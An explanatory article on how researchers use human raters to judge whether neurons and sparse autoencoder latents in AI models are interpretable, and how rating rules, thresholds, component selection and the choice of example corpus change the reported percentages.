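# How people judge whether AI model internals are interpretable, and how the rating protocol changes the result

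## From activations to a claim that a component is interpretable

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers decide how to train the network, but the training process sets the weights, and nobody can tell what the network has learned just by reading them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description.

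People supply much of the evidence for the descriptions. A researcher collects texts or images that strongly activate one part of the network and asks a person whether they have something in common. The researcher repeats this for other parts and reports the share for which the answer was yes. A claim such as "75% of the units we found are interpretable" usually comes from a procedure like this.

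### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, and these numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models and many vision models, a layer contains attention heads and neurons. An attention head gives a weight to each position in the text and brings in information from the positions with large weights. Neurons work on one position at a time. If *h* is the list of numbers arriving at that position, the layer computes

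a = σ(W₁h + b₁)

where W₁ and b₁ are weights and σ is a simple function, in the original design one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *a* is the activation of one neuron. The general word for anything a researcher might try to explain in this way, a neuron or a head or some combination of neurons, is a component.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that is active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the study's own small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Attention heads can also be polysemantic.

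The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as Bricken and colleagues show with a toy case. Their model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it sees four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with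 two meanings, although nothing is in superposition.

Polysemanticity limits how neurons can be used in practice. An engineer who wanted a warning whenever the model handled Korean text could not rely on the neuron above, because it also responds to citations and web traffic. A component with one meaning could be used to trigger such a warning, or to change one behaviour without affecting the others.

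The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt to find such components. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here *x* is the list of activations at one position, *b* is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction (a weighted mix of neurons), and fᵢ(x) is the amount of that direction present. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. Many papers call latents "features", a word that also has several other meanings. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of *x* and penalises the sum of the fᵢ, so most latents have zero activation on any given token. Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons in terms of 4,096 latents, using eight billion sets of activations.

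### Why researchers ask people

Neither of the two quantities an SAE is trained on measures meaning. Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric of dictionary quality and tried one based on the total information in the dictionary and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They concluded that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, so it depends partly on the human. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and holds all the same information, yet nobody obviously understands the data better for having it. They argue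 that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person receiving it. For example, one of the latents in *Towards Monosemanticity* is active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, which a programmer would recognize at once but most other people would see as gibberish. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, add that many everyday categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions, so a researcher who wants to know whether some images belong together has little choice but to find out whether people think they do.

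The other reason is that researchers rarely know a component's true function. They know it when they have written the weights by hand or compiled a program into them, but not when the model was trained in the ordinary way. People therefore have to judge, and their judgement has two known weaknesses. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people tend to project familiar concepts onto a model that may be using unfamiliar ones. A network may also have concepts for which people have no words, which Barez and colleagues allow for in their definition of "concept". So when a rater says a component is not interpretable, it may have no pattern, or it may have one that a person wouldn't recognise.

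### One latent through a rating study

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know what share of the latents are interpretable in the dictionary of an SAE trained on a mid-sized language model. One of them is latent 812.

Rating the whole dictionary would take months, so the researcher draws 250 latents at random. Fifty of them are not active on any text in the sample, so the researcher has nothing to show for them and removes them. Latent 812 is among the 200 that remain. The choice of which latents to remove affects the results, and real studies make it differently. Bricken and colleagues set aside 460 of their 4,096 latents because they were never or almost never active. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) started one analysis with 10,000 latents and kept 2,061, after removing those that were rare and those that stopped activating when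 the surrounding text was cut short.

Next the researcher runs the model over a few million tokens and saves the ten passages on which latent 812 is most active, called its top activating examples. All ten come from recipes, with phrases like "two cups of flour" and "a tablespoon of oil". If the researcher had also sampled passages on which the latent is weakly active, some would have come from laboratory protocols and instructions for mixing cement. Bricken and colleagues divided the range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when a rater sees only the top activating examples.

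The researcher then decides how to display the passages, including how many words of context to show, whether to highlight the token on which the latent is active, and whether to add information about the latent's effect on the model's output. In a study of vision models, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed each participant one synthetic and nine natural images that strongly activate the latent, with a heatmap for each natural image showing where the latent is active.

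A rater looks at latent 812 for twenty seconds, types "cooking measurements" and ticks "interpretable". Researchers also choose who the raters are and whether they answer with a tick, a score on a rubric or a description in their own words. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing whether each item was a latent or a neuron. The median latent interval scored 12 and the median neuron interval scored 0, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people online and analysed the answers of the 377 who passed their checks.

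Finally, the researcher calculated the percentage of latents rated "interpretable", which was 150 out of 200, or 75%. Adding the fifty silent latents back into the denominator would lower it to 60%. If the researcher had hired a second rater and counted only the latents that both accepted, the figure would have stayed the same or fallen.

### Three claims that one percentage can seem to support

The 75% could appear in a paper as evidence for any of three statements about the dictionary. It is useful to give them names.

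**Recognition** means that a person who looks at the examples quickly finds a pattern. The study measured this more or less directly, and it matters to anyone who has to browse thousands of latents, but it is little evidence about the model. Sharkey and colleagues note that people find plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a 2021 result that the top examples of random directions show coherent patterns about as often as those of trained neurons. People's confidence that they have understood a latent doesn't help much either. Colin and colleagues compared six vision models, and participants were most confident when describing latents from DINOv2, a model trained without labels (3.68 on a five-point scale). But DINOv2 ranked last both when participants had to click on the place in a new image where the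 latent was active and on how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

**Prediction** means that the pattern tells you when the component is active. If the pattern for latent 812 is cooking measurements, the text should contain one when the latent is active, and the latent should be active when the text contains one. Bricken and colleagues call the first property specificity and the second sensitivity, and they tested both on a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Its sensitivity is weaker. For example, it misses the prefix "al-", which another latent picks up.

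Top activating examples give evidence about specificity, at least for the strongest activations. They cannot show sensitivity, because raters never see the texts on which the latent should have been active but was not. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity by having a language model write new passages resembling a latent's activating examples. Among 1,347 latents with high scores on an automated test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blinded check, people judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. Poor passages therefore do not explain the failures. The 82 latents are 6% of the sample, which is a modest failure rate, but the authors concede that selecting latents by their scores may favour simple ones.

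Results for neurons are much worse. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 neurons from the older language model GPT-2 XL whose explanations, written by GPT-4, had scored very well on an automated test. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active. (The paper calls these figures precision and recall because it treats the explanation as the predictor; the 64% corresponds to what Bricken and colleagues call sensitivity.) A poor explanation can easily get a good score. If a neuron is active on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", only a text containing "2001" will reveal the mistake, and a small sample from a large corpus will seldom include one.

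A claim about **use** is a claim that the model uses the component in the way the explanation suggests. No number of examples of when the component is active can establish this. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states that a causal claim requires intervening on the latent and measuring what changes in the model. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic latent. When they set its activation to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. Huang and colleagues tried something similar on their neurons, with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with the value it takes for a different year and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the role described in their explanations.

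What activates a latent can differ from what the latent then does to the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats these as separate operations, either of which may be interpretable without the other. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 language models on both and found that high scores rarely occurred together. One latent was reliably active on the word "primary", but turning it up had no useful effect on the text, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". The two did agree for Arabic script, but that result comes from a single-layer model, where a latent acts almost directly on the output, and there is no strong reason to expect the same agreement in deep models. Latent 812 might well only raise the probability of the word "of", in which case "cooking measurements" would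 be a fair description of when it is active but a poor one of its effect.

### False positives, false negatives, inflation and deflation

Whether the rater's tick for latent 812 was a mistake depends on which of these claims the researcher goes on to make. A false positive is a component that the study counts as interpretable although the claim does not hold for it. A false negative is a component that the study rejects although the claim does hold. If a study rates N components, then

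reported share − true share = (false positives − false negatives) / N

A protocol inflates the result when this difference is positive and deflates it when it is negative. The invented study might look like this, with the same 150 ticks in every row:

| Claim | Latents for which it holds (of 200) | False positives | False negatives | Reported 75% minus true share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
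| Recognition | 160 | 5 | 15 | −5 points |
| Prediction | 110 | 45 | 5 | +20 points |
| Use | 40 | 112 | 2 | +55 points |

The same rating protocol can understate the evidence for one claim and overstate it for another, so calling it "biased" means little without saying what the percentage is supposed to show.

Ratings are sometimes deflated too, though this gets less attention than inflation. Bricken and colleagues mention latents that made sense to them only after closer inspection. Tian and colleagues looked at latents with high sensitivity and low automated interpretability scores, and attributed most of these cases to noise in the scoring because the latents looked interpretable to them. Claims about use can also meet false negatives when raters see only activating examples. Arad and colleagues describe a latent that clearly pushes the model towards writing about hair, but the tokens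 that activate it show no connection to hair, so these raters could not discover its effect.

False positives and false negatives can also cancel out. A study with thirty of each reports the right percentage of interpretable components but is wrong about sixty of the components it rated. This is harmless when the aim is to compare two dictionaries as wholes, but it is a serious problem for an engineer who picks one latent that was judged interpretable and uses it to trigger an alarm.

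## What raters are asked: definitions, rubrics and thresholds

A rater's verdict that a latent is interpretable means little unless you know what the rater was asked. Researchers have asked raters whether a component shows any recurring pattern, whether one pattern covers most of its strongest examples, whether it has a single meaning, and whether someone else's explanation of it is plausible. They tend to report the answers to all four questions as interpretability. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that there is no consensus on how to measure it.

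### Yes-or-no rules

Geva, Schuster and colleagues used a very lenient rule in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model, ten per layer, and asked graduate students to find patterns in the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. A pattern counted if it occurred in at least 3 of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, so by this rule 100% of the sample was interpretable.

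The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which together covered 65–80% of the sentence beginnings. If the patterns didn't overlap, a typical one would cover only about five of the 25. A polysemantic neuron with several clear meanings easily passes this rule. Geva and colleagues argued that a pattern would be unlikely to turn up three times in sentences drawn at random, which is a fair reason to think the neuron has some connection to the pattern, but only weak evidence that the pattern explains the neuron.

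Anthropic researchers later asked whether a single rule covered 80% of a neuron's strongest activations, which would mean 20 of 25 examples instead of 3. They accepted only about 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models. The two teams studied different models, so the wording may not explain the whole gap between 100% and 35%, but neither number can be interpreted as "the share of neurons that are interpretable" without the criterion used.

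Smaller differences in wording can change ratings too. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters whether there was an explanation of a latent's behaviour, in particular for its highest activating examples, and offered the answers Yes, Maybe and No. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) offered the same answers but asked whether the latent was "mostly monosemantic". If a latent is active on both chess notation and Polish surnames, a careful rater could explain both patterns and answer Yes to the first question but No to the second.

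A definition can also be tied to the subject matter. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) covers a model that reads gene names, and counts a latent as interpretable only if it is consistently active on specific genes or gene families. Of 20 latents, 7 (35%) qualified. The rejected latents included one active on the token "OL" in GOLGA4, GOLGA8A and GOLPH3, one on "ME" in MEIS2 and MEF2A, and one on a final "2" in gene names. These patterns are easy to see, and accepting those three latents would raise the result to 50%, but a biologist might reasonably have no use for them.

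All of these rules can support a claim of recognition, and the 80% rule also gives some evidence of specificity at the top of the activation range. None of them tests sensitivity, so they cannot establish prediction. They give evidence of use only if raters also see the component's effect on the output.

### The Softmax Linear Units study

The 80% rule comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, who wanted to build language models with more interpretable neurons. They replaced the function σ, which turns the inputs of a layer's neurons into activations, with

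SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each input by its share lets large inputs suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The team hoped that this would push the model to give each concept its own neuron.

Three of the paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the neurons. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with the activations highlighted in shades of red. They spent one to two minutes looking for a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. They marked the neuron interpretable if that rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The neurons came in random order, and the raters did not know which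 model each came from.

The team compared ordinary and SoLU models at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, and rated 60 neurons from each model. They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the SoLU models' extra normalization step but not the new function, for a total of 660. In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons rated interpretable was about 35% for ordinary models and about 60% for SoLU models. The model with only the extra normalization fell about halfway between the two. At 64 layers, or about 50 billion parameters, the share was 33% for the ordinary model and 42% for the SoLU model, a difference that could be due to chance with only 60 neurons rated per model.

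Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank. They suggested, among other explanations, that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to identify in two minutes. If so, the time limit was part of the definition of interpretability, because a neuron that a rater would need ten minutes to understand counted as uninterpretable.

The raters also disagreed about the ordinary models, and this changes the size of the effect considerably:

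| | Ordinary models | SoLU models | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rater | about 20% | about 60% | 40 points, or 3 times |
| The other two raters | about 40% | about 60% | 20 points, or 1.5 times |
| Reported overall, 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% | 25 points, or 1.7 times |

Three raters like the first would have reported that the new design tripled the number of interpretable neurons, while three like the others would have reported a 50% increase. The published figure averages these two standards, so a different mix of raters would have changed it.

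After revealing which neurons came from which model, the team discussed the disagreement. They had the impression that the first rater had applied a stricter standard and been less willing to ignore small activations. This could explain why the stricter ratings were 20 points lower for the ordinary models but no lower for the SoLU models. SoLU suppresses small activations, so a rater who objects to faint, unrelated highlights would see fewer of them in a SoLU model. Elhage and colleagues thought the effect might be larger under a stricter definition, but hesitated to draw a strong inference.

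The raters also judged a cleaner signal than the one later layers receive, because they saw activations from before the extra normalization. SoLU on its own made the models perform noticeably worse, and the team recovered the loss with this normalization, which scales up the layer's output when it is small. For a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", one author sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the normalization. Unrelated examples were much more common afterwards, especially where the neuron was only weakly active. The check was informal and the author knew which examples were which, but the difference was striking enough that the team believed it.

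Elhage and colleagues have since added a note saying they have become more pessimistic about this metric. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least when somebody is trying to make the strong activations clean. They still think it is interesting to know whether the top activations have a single meaning, but consider the metric probably a poor guide for choosing between model designs, which is what they had used it for. The result is still decent evidence that people who browse SoLU neurons find patterns quickly, but it is no longer good evidence that those patterns predict when the neurons are active.

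### Adding up a rubric

The manual study in *Towards Monosemanticity* was partly a response to this weakness. Bricken and colleagues had their rater, Adam Jermyn, form an interpretation from the whole range of a component's activations and from the tokens it makes more likely in the model's output. He then scored intervals of the range separately, on five items:

| Item | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
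| Consistency of the activating tokens with it | 0–5 |
| Consistency of the output tokens with it | 0–3 |
| If some output tokens don't fit, whether their effects differ clearly in size from those that do | 0 or 1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

The points add up to 15, but the maximum is 14 because a perfect score for the output tokens leaves no misfits to rate in the next item. The median of 0 for neurons means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. The typical latent interval scored 12 out of 14.

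This rubric is much more informative than a tick, and it is the only one so far that scores both the tokens that activate a component and the output tokens it affects. The total is harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues called their threshold of 8 very subjective. Suppose the rater is confident in a specific interpretation, which gives 6 points. If the activating tokens fit perfectly and the output tokens don't fit at all, the total is 11. If the output tokens fit perfectly and the activating tokens in that interval don't fit at all, the total is 9. Both totals are above 8, so passing the threshold does not by itself show that the interpretation predicts when the component activates, or that it describes how the model uses the component.

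The median of 12 is better evidence than the threshold. An interval can reach 12 only with at least 3 of the 5 points for activating tokens. It needs just one point from the two items on output, however, so a reader who cares about use would want the item scores instead of the sum. (When the team shuffled the model's weights, the output item fell to zero, so it does respond to something the model has learned.)

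The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, so latents were almost certainly easier to interpret. It is much less clear how useful the interpretations are in absolute terms. An engineer who builds an alarm on a latent needs to know how many false alarms to expect, and cannot calculate that from a score of 12 out of 14.

The same goes for the rise from 35% to 60% in the SoLU study. Suppose a researcher wants to follow a computation through five neurons, and whether one neuron is interpretable doesn't depend on the others. The researcher would understand all five in about 0.5% of cases at the 35% rate and about 8% at the 60% rate. This is a fifteenfold improvement, but about 92% of the computations would still include at least one unexplained neuron.

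### Scales and plausibility ratings

For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), machine learning researchers wrote a description of each component and then rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen latents 52.8. These means are useful for comparing groups, but they can't be used to count the components for which any of the three claims holds. The latents could average 52.8 if they all seemed half clear, or if half scored 100 and the rest about 6.

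The study also gives an example of instructions affecting what people notice. Raters often described latents by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. The authors called this a design bias and suggested trying other instructions. The bias may have affected their own comparison, in which latents that mattered for subject-verb agreement averaged 62.3 and latents that mattered for guessing people's professions from their biographies averaged 81.5. Some of that gap could be because raters were looking for topics in latents that track grammar.

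The raters in *Sparse Feature Circuits* could also see which output tokens changed most when the researchers switched the component off. Those changes are evidence of how the model uses the component, but raters who give a single interpretability score combine them with everything else they see. Rating the component's effect on its own would have kept this evidence separate.

Short scales with a description for each end are easier to apply consistently, but they have the same limits. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), language models rated a latent's top 15 contexts from 1 (unrelated activations) to 5 (a clear unifying theme). Such a score measures whether the rater recognizes a theme. It can also reflect how a component is presented rather than a property of the component itself. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models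 rated how clearly sets of four generated images shared a meaning. Three image-generation methods received different scores on the same 100 latents, so the differences came from the images, and a latent with a low score may just have had bad images.

In a plausibility rating, the rater is given an explanation and judges whether it is believable. Raters don't have to find the pattern themselves, which should reduce false negatives for obscure patterns but also makes it easier to accept a wrong explanation that sounds good. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two authors rated explanations of 40 latents this way, without seeing the automated scores. Each explanation stated what activates the latent, what the latent does to the output and how the two are connected. The raters scored how well the input and output descriptions fit and how plausible the connection was, from 1 to 5, with 4 or more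 counting as a pass.

These ratings are more direct evidence about use than any of the others, because the explanations drew on experiments that changed the latent's activation. Most of the support for the claim still comes from the experiments. If raters had seen only activating texts and a fluent sentence about the latent's effect, a rating of 5 would have shown only that the sentence was believable.

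### Where to draw the line

The same ratings can support very different conclusions, depending on how they are counted. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) compared an SAE with a transcoder, a similar network that learns to reproduce a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. They rated 50 random latents from each without knowing which network a latent came from. They rated 41 transcoder latents interpretable, 8 maybe and 1 uninterpretable, compared with 38, 8 and 4 for the SAE. Of the interpretable latents, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE were "context-free", meaning they seemed to respond to one token wherever it appeared.

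| What counts as a success | Transcoder | SAE | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable or maybe | 98% | 92% | 6 points |
| Interpretable | 82% | 76% | 6 points |
| Interpretable and not context-free | 70% | 44% | 26 points |

Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the two were about equally interpretable, which is a fair reading of the first two rows. The last row would support claiming a large advantage for transcoders. Which row is right depends on the claim. A latent that responds to every "the" is easy to recognise and predict, so it belongs in counts of recognisable or predictable latents, but a researcher learns almost nothing from it about what the model works out from context.

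Graded scores are just as sensitive to the pass mark. In *From Input to Output*, an automated judge scored explanations of 250 latents before and after an AI agent revised them. To pass, an explanation had to score at least 4 out of 5 for the connection between its two ends and pass other tests. Revision raised the pass rate from 8% to 80%. When the connection had to score 5 and the other tests stayed the same, the rate rose from 3.2% to 16.4%, so the gain fell from 72 percentage points to about 13. Most explanations that passed at 4 failed at 5, though the rubric's wording changed only from "clear" to "strongly supported".

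Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2 instead of using a cut-off. Their new type of SAE scored 0.13 higher on average than the standard type, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This scoring keeps more information than a cut-off, but it assumes that the steps from No to Maybe and from Maybe to Yes are equal.

A lenient threshold makes sense when the ratings are a first screening. Elhage and colleagues expected their raters to miss some neurons with simple, correct explanations, and a lenient rule loses fewer of these. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, describe such a loss in a model that predicts protein structures. They asked a language model to pick which of five stretches of protein did not activate a latent, and passed the latent if the language model was right at least half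 the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One latent failed with a score of 42%, even though a database of known binding sites supported its description, which linked it to zinc binding.

The drawback of a lenient rule is that nearly everything passes. A rule that accepts all 160 neurons does not separate good neurons from bad ones, and it would not have shown any benefit from SoLU. The 98% and 92% in the table above are already close to 100%.

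Strict thresholds are better when people will rely on individual components, since a false positive then means relying on a component that was misread. But a stricter threshold only catches mistakes that are visible in the examples raters see. The two raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked at 20 top activating examples for each latent and set a relatively high bar. They still expected false positives, including polysemantic latents that they had confidently misread. Requiring 95% consistency among the top examples instead of 80% would not reveal a second meaning that appears only at weak activations.

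A strict threshold for consistency can also favour the least interesting components, because the easiest way to be consistent is to respond to one token or one amino acid. Of the 141 latents that Jedryszek and Crook tested, 17 passed, and 16 of those would also have passed under a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted. Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee that a description is right either. Jedryszek and Crook could test 16 of the claims that the 17 descriptions made about biological context, and 11 held up.

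Whether a lenient or a strict threshold is more cautious depends on the purpose. I would use a lenient one for screening. For a component that has to work on its own, I would use a strict one and require evidence from outside the top examples.

The choice of threshold does less harm when researchers make it before they see the ratings and publish the count for every answer, as Dunefsky and colleagues did. An early vision study, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), kept the detail in another way. Paid workers named the common theme of a unit's top images and marked the images that fitted it, and each unit's score was the percentage that fitted. The paper's plot includes only units above 75%, but with a score for every unit, anyone can apply a different threshold, such as 60% or 90%, without new ratings.

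## Which components and examples raters are shown

Researchers choose which latents to include in a study and which passages raters see for each one. Both choices can raise or lower the final percentage of latents rated interpretable.

### Choosing the components

Ratings of a random sample of latents support a claim about the whole dictionary. If the researcher picks the latents with the largest effect on some task, the ratings can be much higher, but they only support a claim about those latents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports both kinds of ratings for latents and neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers drew one group of latents and one group of neurons at random. Each of the other groups contains the 30 latents or neurons with the largest estimated effect on one of two tasks. In the first task, the model must choose a verb that agrees with a distant subject. For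 example, after "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do". In the second, a classifier built on the model predicts people's professions from their biographies.

| How the researchers chose the components | Latents, mean rating (0–100) | Neurons, mean rating (0–100) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 | 20.2 |
| Effect on verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
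| Effect on guessing professions | 81.5 | 36.0 | 45.5 |

Latents and neurons can be compared fairly only within a row, so 62.3 should be compared with 30.2, and 81.5 with 36.0. Differences down a column show the effect of selection. Comparing the best latents (81.5) with random neurons (32.6) gives a gap of 48.9 points, but 28.7 of those points come from selecting latents for the task and only 20.2 from using latents instead of neurons.

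Selecting components by importance raised the ratings of latents by 9.5 and 28.7 points but hardly changed those of neurons (−2.4 and +3.4), so important components are not always easier to interpret. The task probably matters too. In the biographies used to train the classifier, gender predicted profession perfectly, and many of the important latents detect gendered pronouns or names. A latent that is active on "she" is very easy to recognise, so the 81.5 rating is a poor guide to how raters would judge the latents behind a subtler behaviour.

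Selecting by importance can also pick out artefacts of training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same SAEs several times from different random starting points and checked whether each latent had a close match in another run. They ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted text without them. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents drawn at random. This happens because a few extremely large activations put most of the variation in the model's activations along a single direction. Each run builds that direction out of different latents, and removing any one of them makes the model's predictions much worse.

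A rater might still see a theme in such a latent, but the theme would reflect one training run more than the model. This problem probably does not affect the ratings in the table. Delisle and Tan did not find it in SAEs with a standard penalty on the sum of activations, the type *Sparse Feature Circuits* used. It was also absent in two Gemma 2 models, where 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred.

Researchers sometimes choose components because they are convenient to study. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) examined attention heads through the neurons those heads activate, and picked neurons that strongly promote one next word. When they used random neurons from the same layers instead, their explanations predicted the heads' activity less well. Starting with easy cases is fine as long as nobody takes the results to describe the average neuron.

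### Components that leave the denominator

Removing latents that a rater cannot judge is reasonable, but the number removed depends on choices that have little to do with interpretability. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran an SAE with 131,000 latents on ten million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus. The share of latents that never activated was 15% with 256-token passages and 5% with 1,024-token passages. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's own training data, it was 1% even with 256-token passages.

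Suppose raters accept 75% of the latents that are active at least once. If the researcher counts silent latents as failures, the acceptance rate is 64% with the first set of passages and 74% with the Pile. Leaving silent latents out, as the study of attention-output SAEs did with its dead latents, gives a stable 75% with both sets, but that rate describes only the active latents.

Stricter filters make this problem worse. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were rare or stopped activating when passages were shortened, which removed 51% of latents from SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% from SAEs with a million. If 90% of the remaining 21% passed some test, the share of the whole million that would pass could be anywhere from 19% to 98%. The filter also makes small and large dictionaries harder to compare, because it removes a different share of each.

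A filter can also make interpretability look lower than it is. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) discards latents that have no activations left after the strongest ones are set aside, because their explanations can't be tested on new examples. Some of these latents may be rare but perfectly consistent.

### Neuron 221 and the choice of corpus

The researcher then needs a corpus to search for examples of the remaining components. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much can depend on the choice of corpus. BERT is an older language model from Google. Its last layer produces a list of 768 numbers that researchers often use as a summary of a sentence, and the paper calls each position in this list a neuron.

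The team ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a dogfight in the Battle of Britain or talks about a new stadium for Everton. In a corpus of novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A rater who saw only one of these corpora could have written a confident explanation that didn't fit the other two.

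To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mix of the 768 positions), or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators checked each set for a shared pattern, which could be a topic, a phrase or something structural such as length, and marked the sentences that fitted it. A pattern had to fit at least three sentences to count. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

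| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither found one | Annotators disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns much more often in top sentences than in random sentences, so they were not just imagining patterns everywhere. But they found patterns as often in the top sentences for random directions as in those for neurons, so finding a pattern was no evidence that the model had given that neuron a meaning. The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 20 points in either direction between neurons and random directions, but they clearly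 rule out a difference as large as the one between top and random sentences.

The rule for combining annotators affects the rate for random sentences most. If a pattern found by one annotator had been enough to count an item as interpretable, the rates would have been 88% for neurons, 100% for random directions and 52% for random sentences. A study with one eager annotator and no control group could therefore label most items "interpretable" even if their sentences were chosen at random.

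The corpus also affected how often annotators found patterns. Across neurons and random directions together, both annotators found a pattern in 42 of the 46 top sets from Quora and the two Wikipedia corpora, but in only 5 of the 12 from novels. For neurons alone, the counts were 17 of 19 and 3 of 6, so a researcher who used only novels would have called half of the neurons interpretable instead of about nine in ten.

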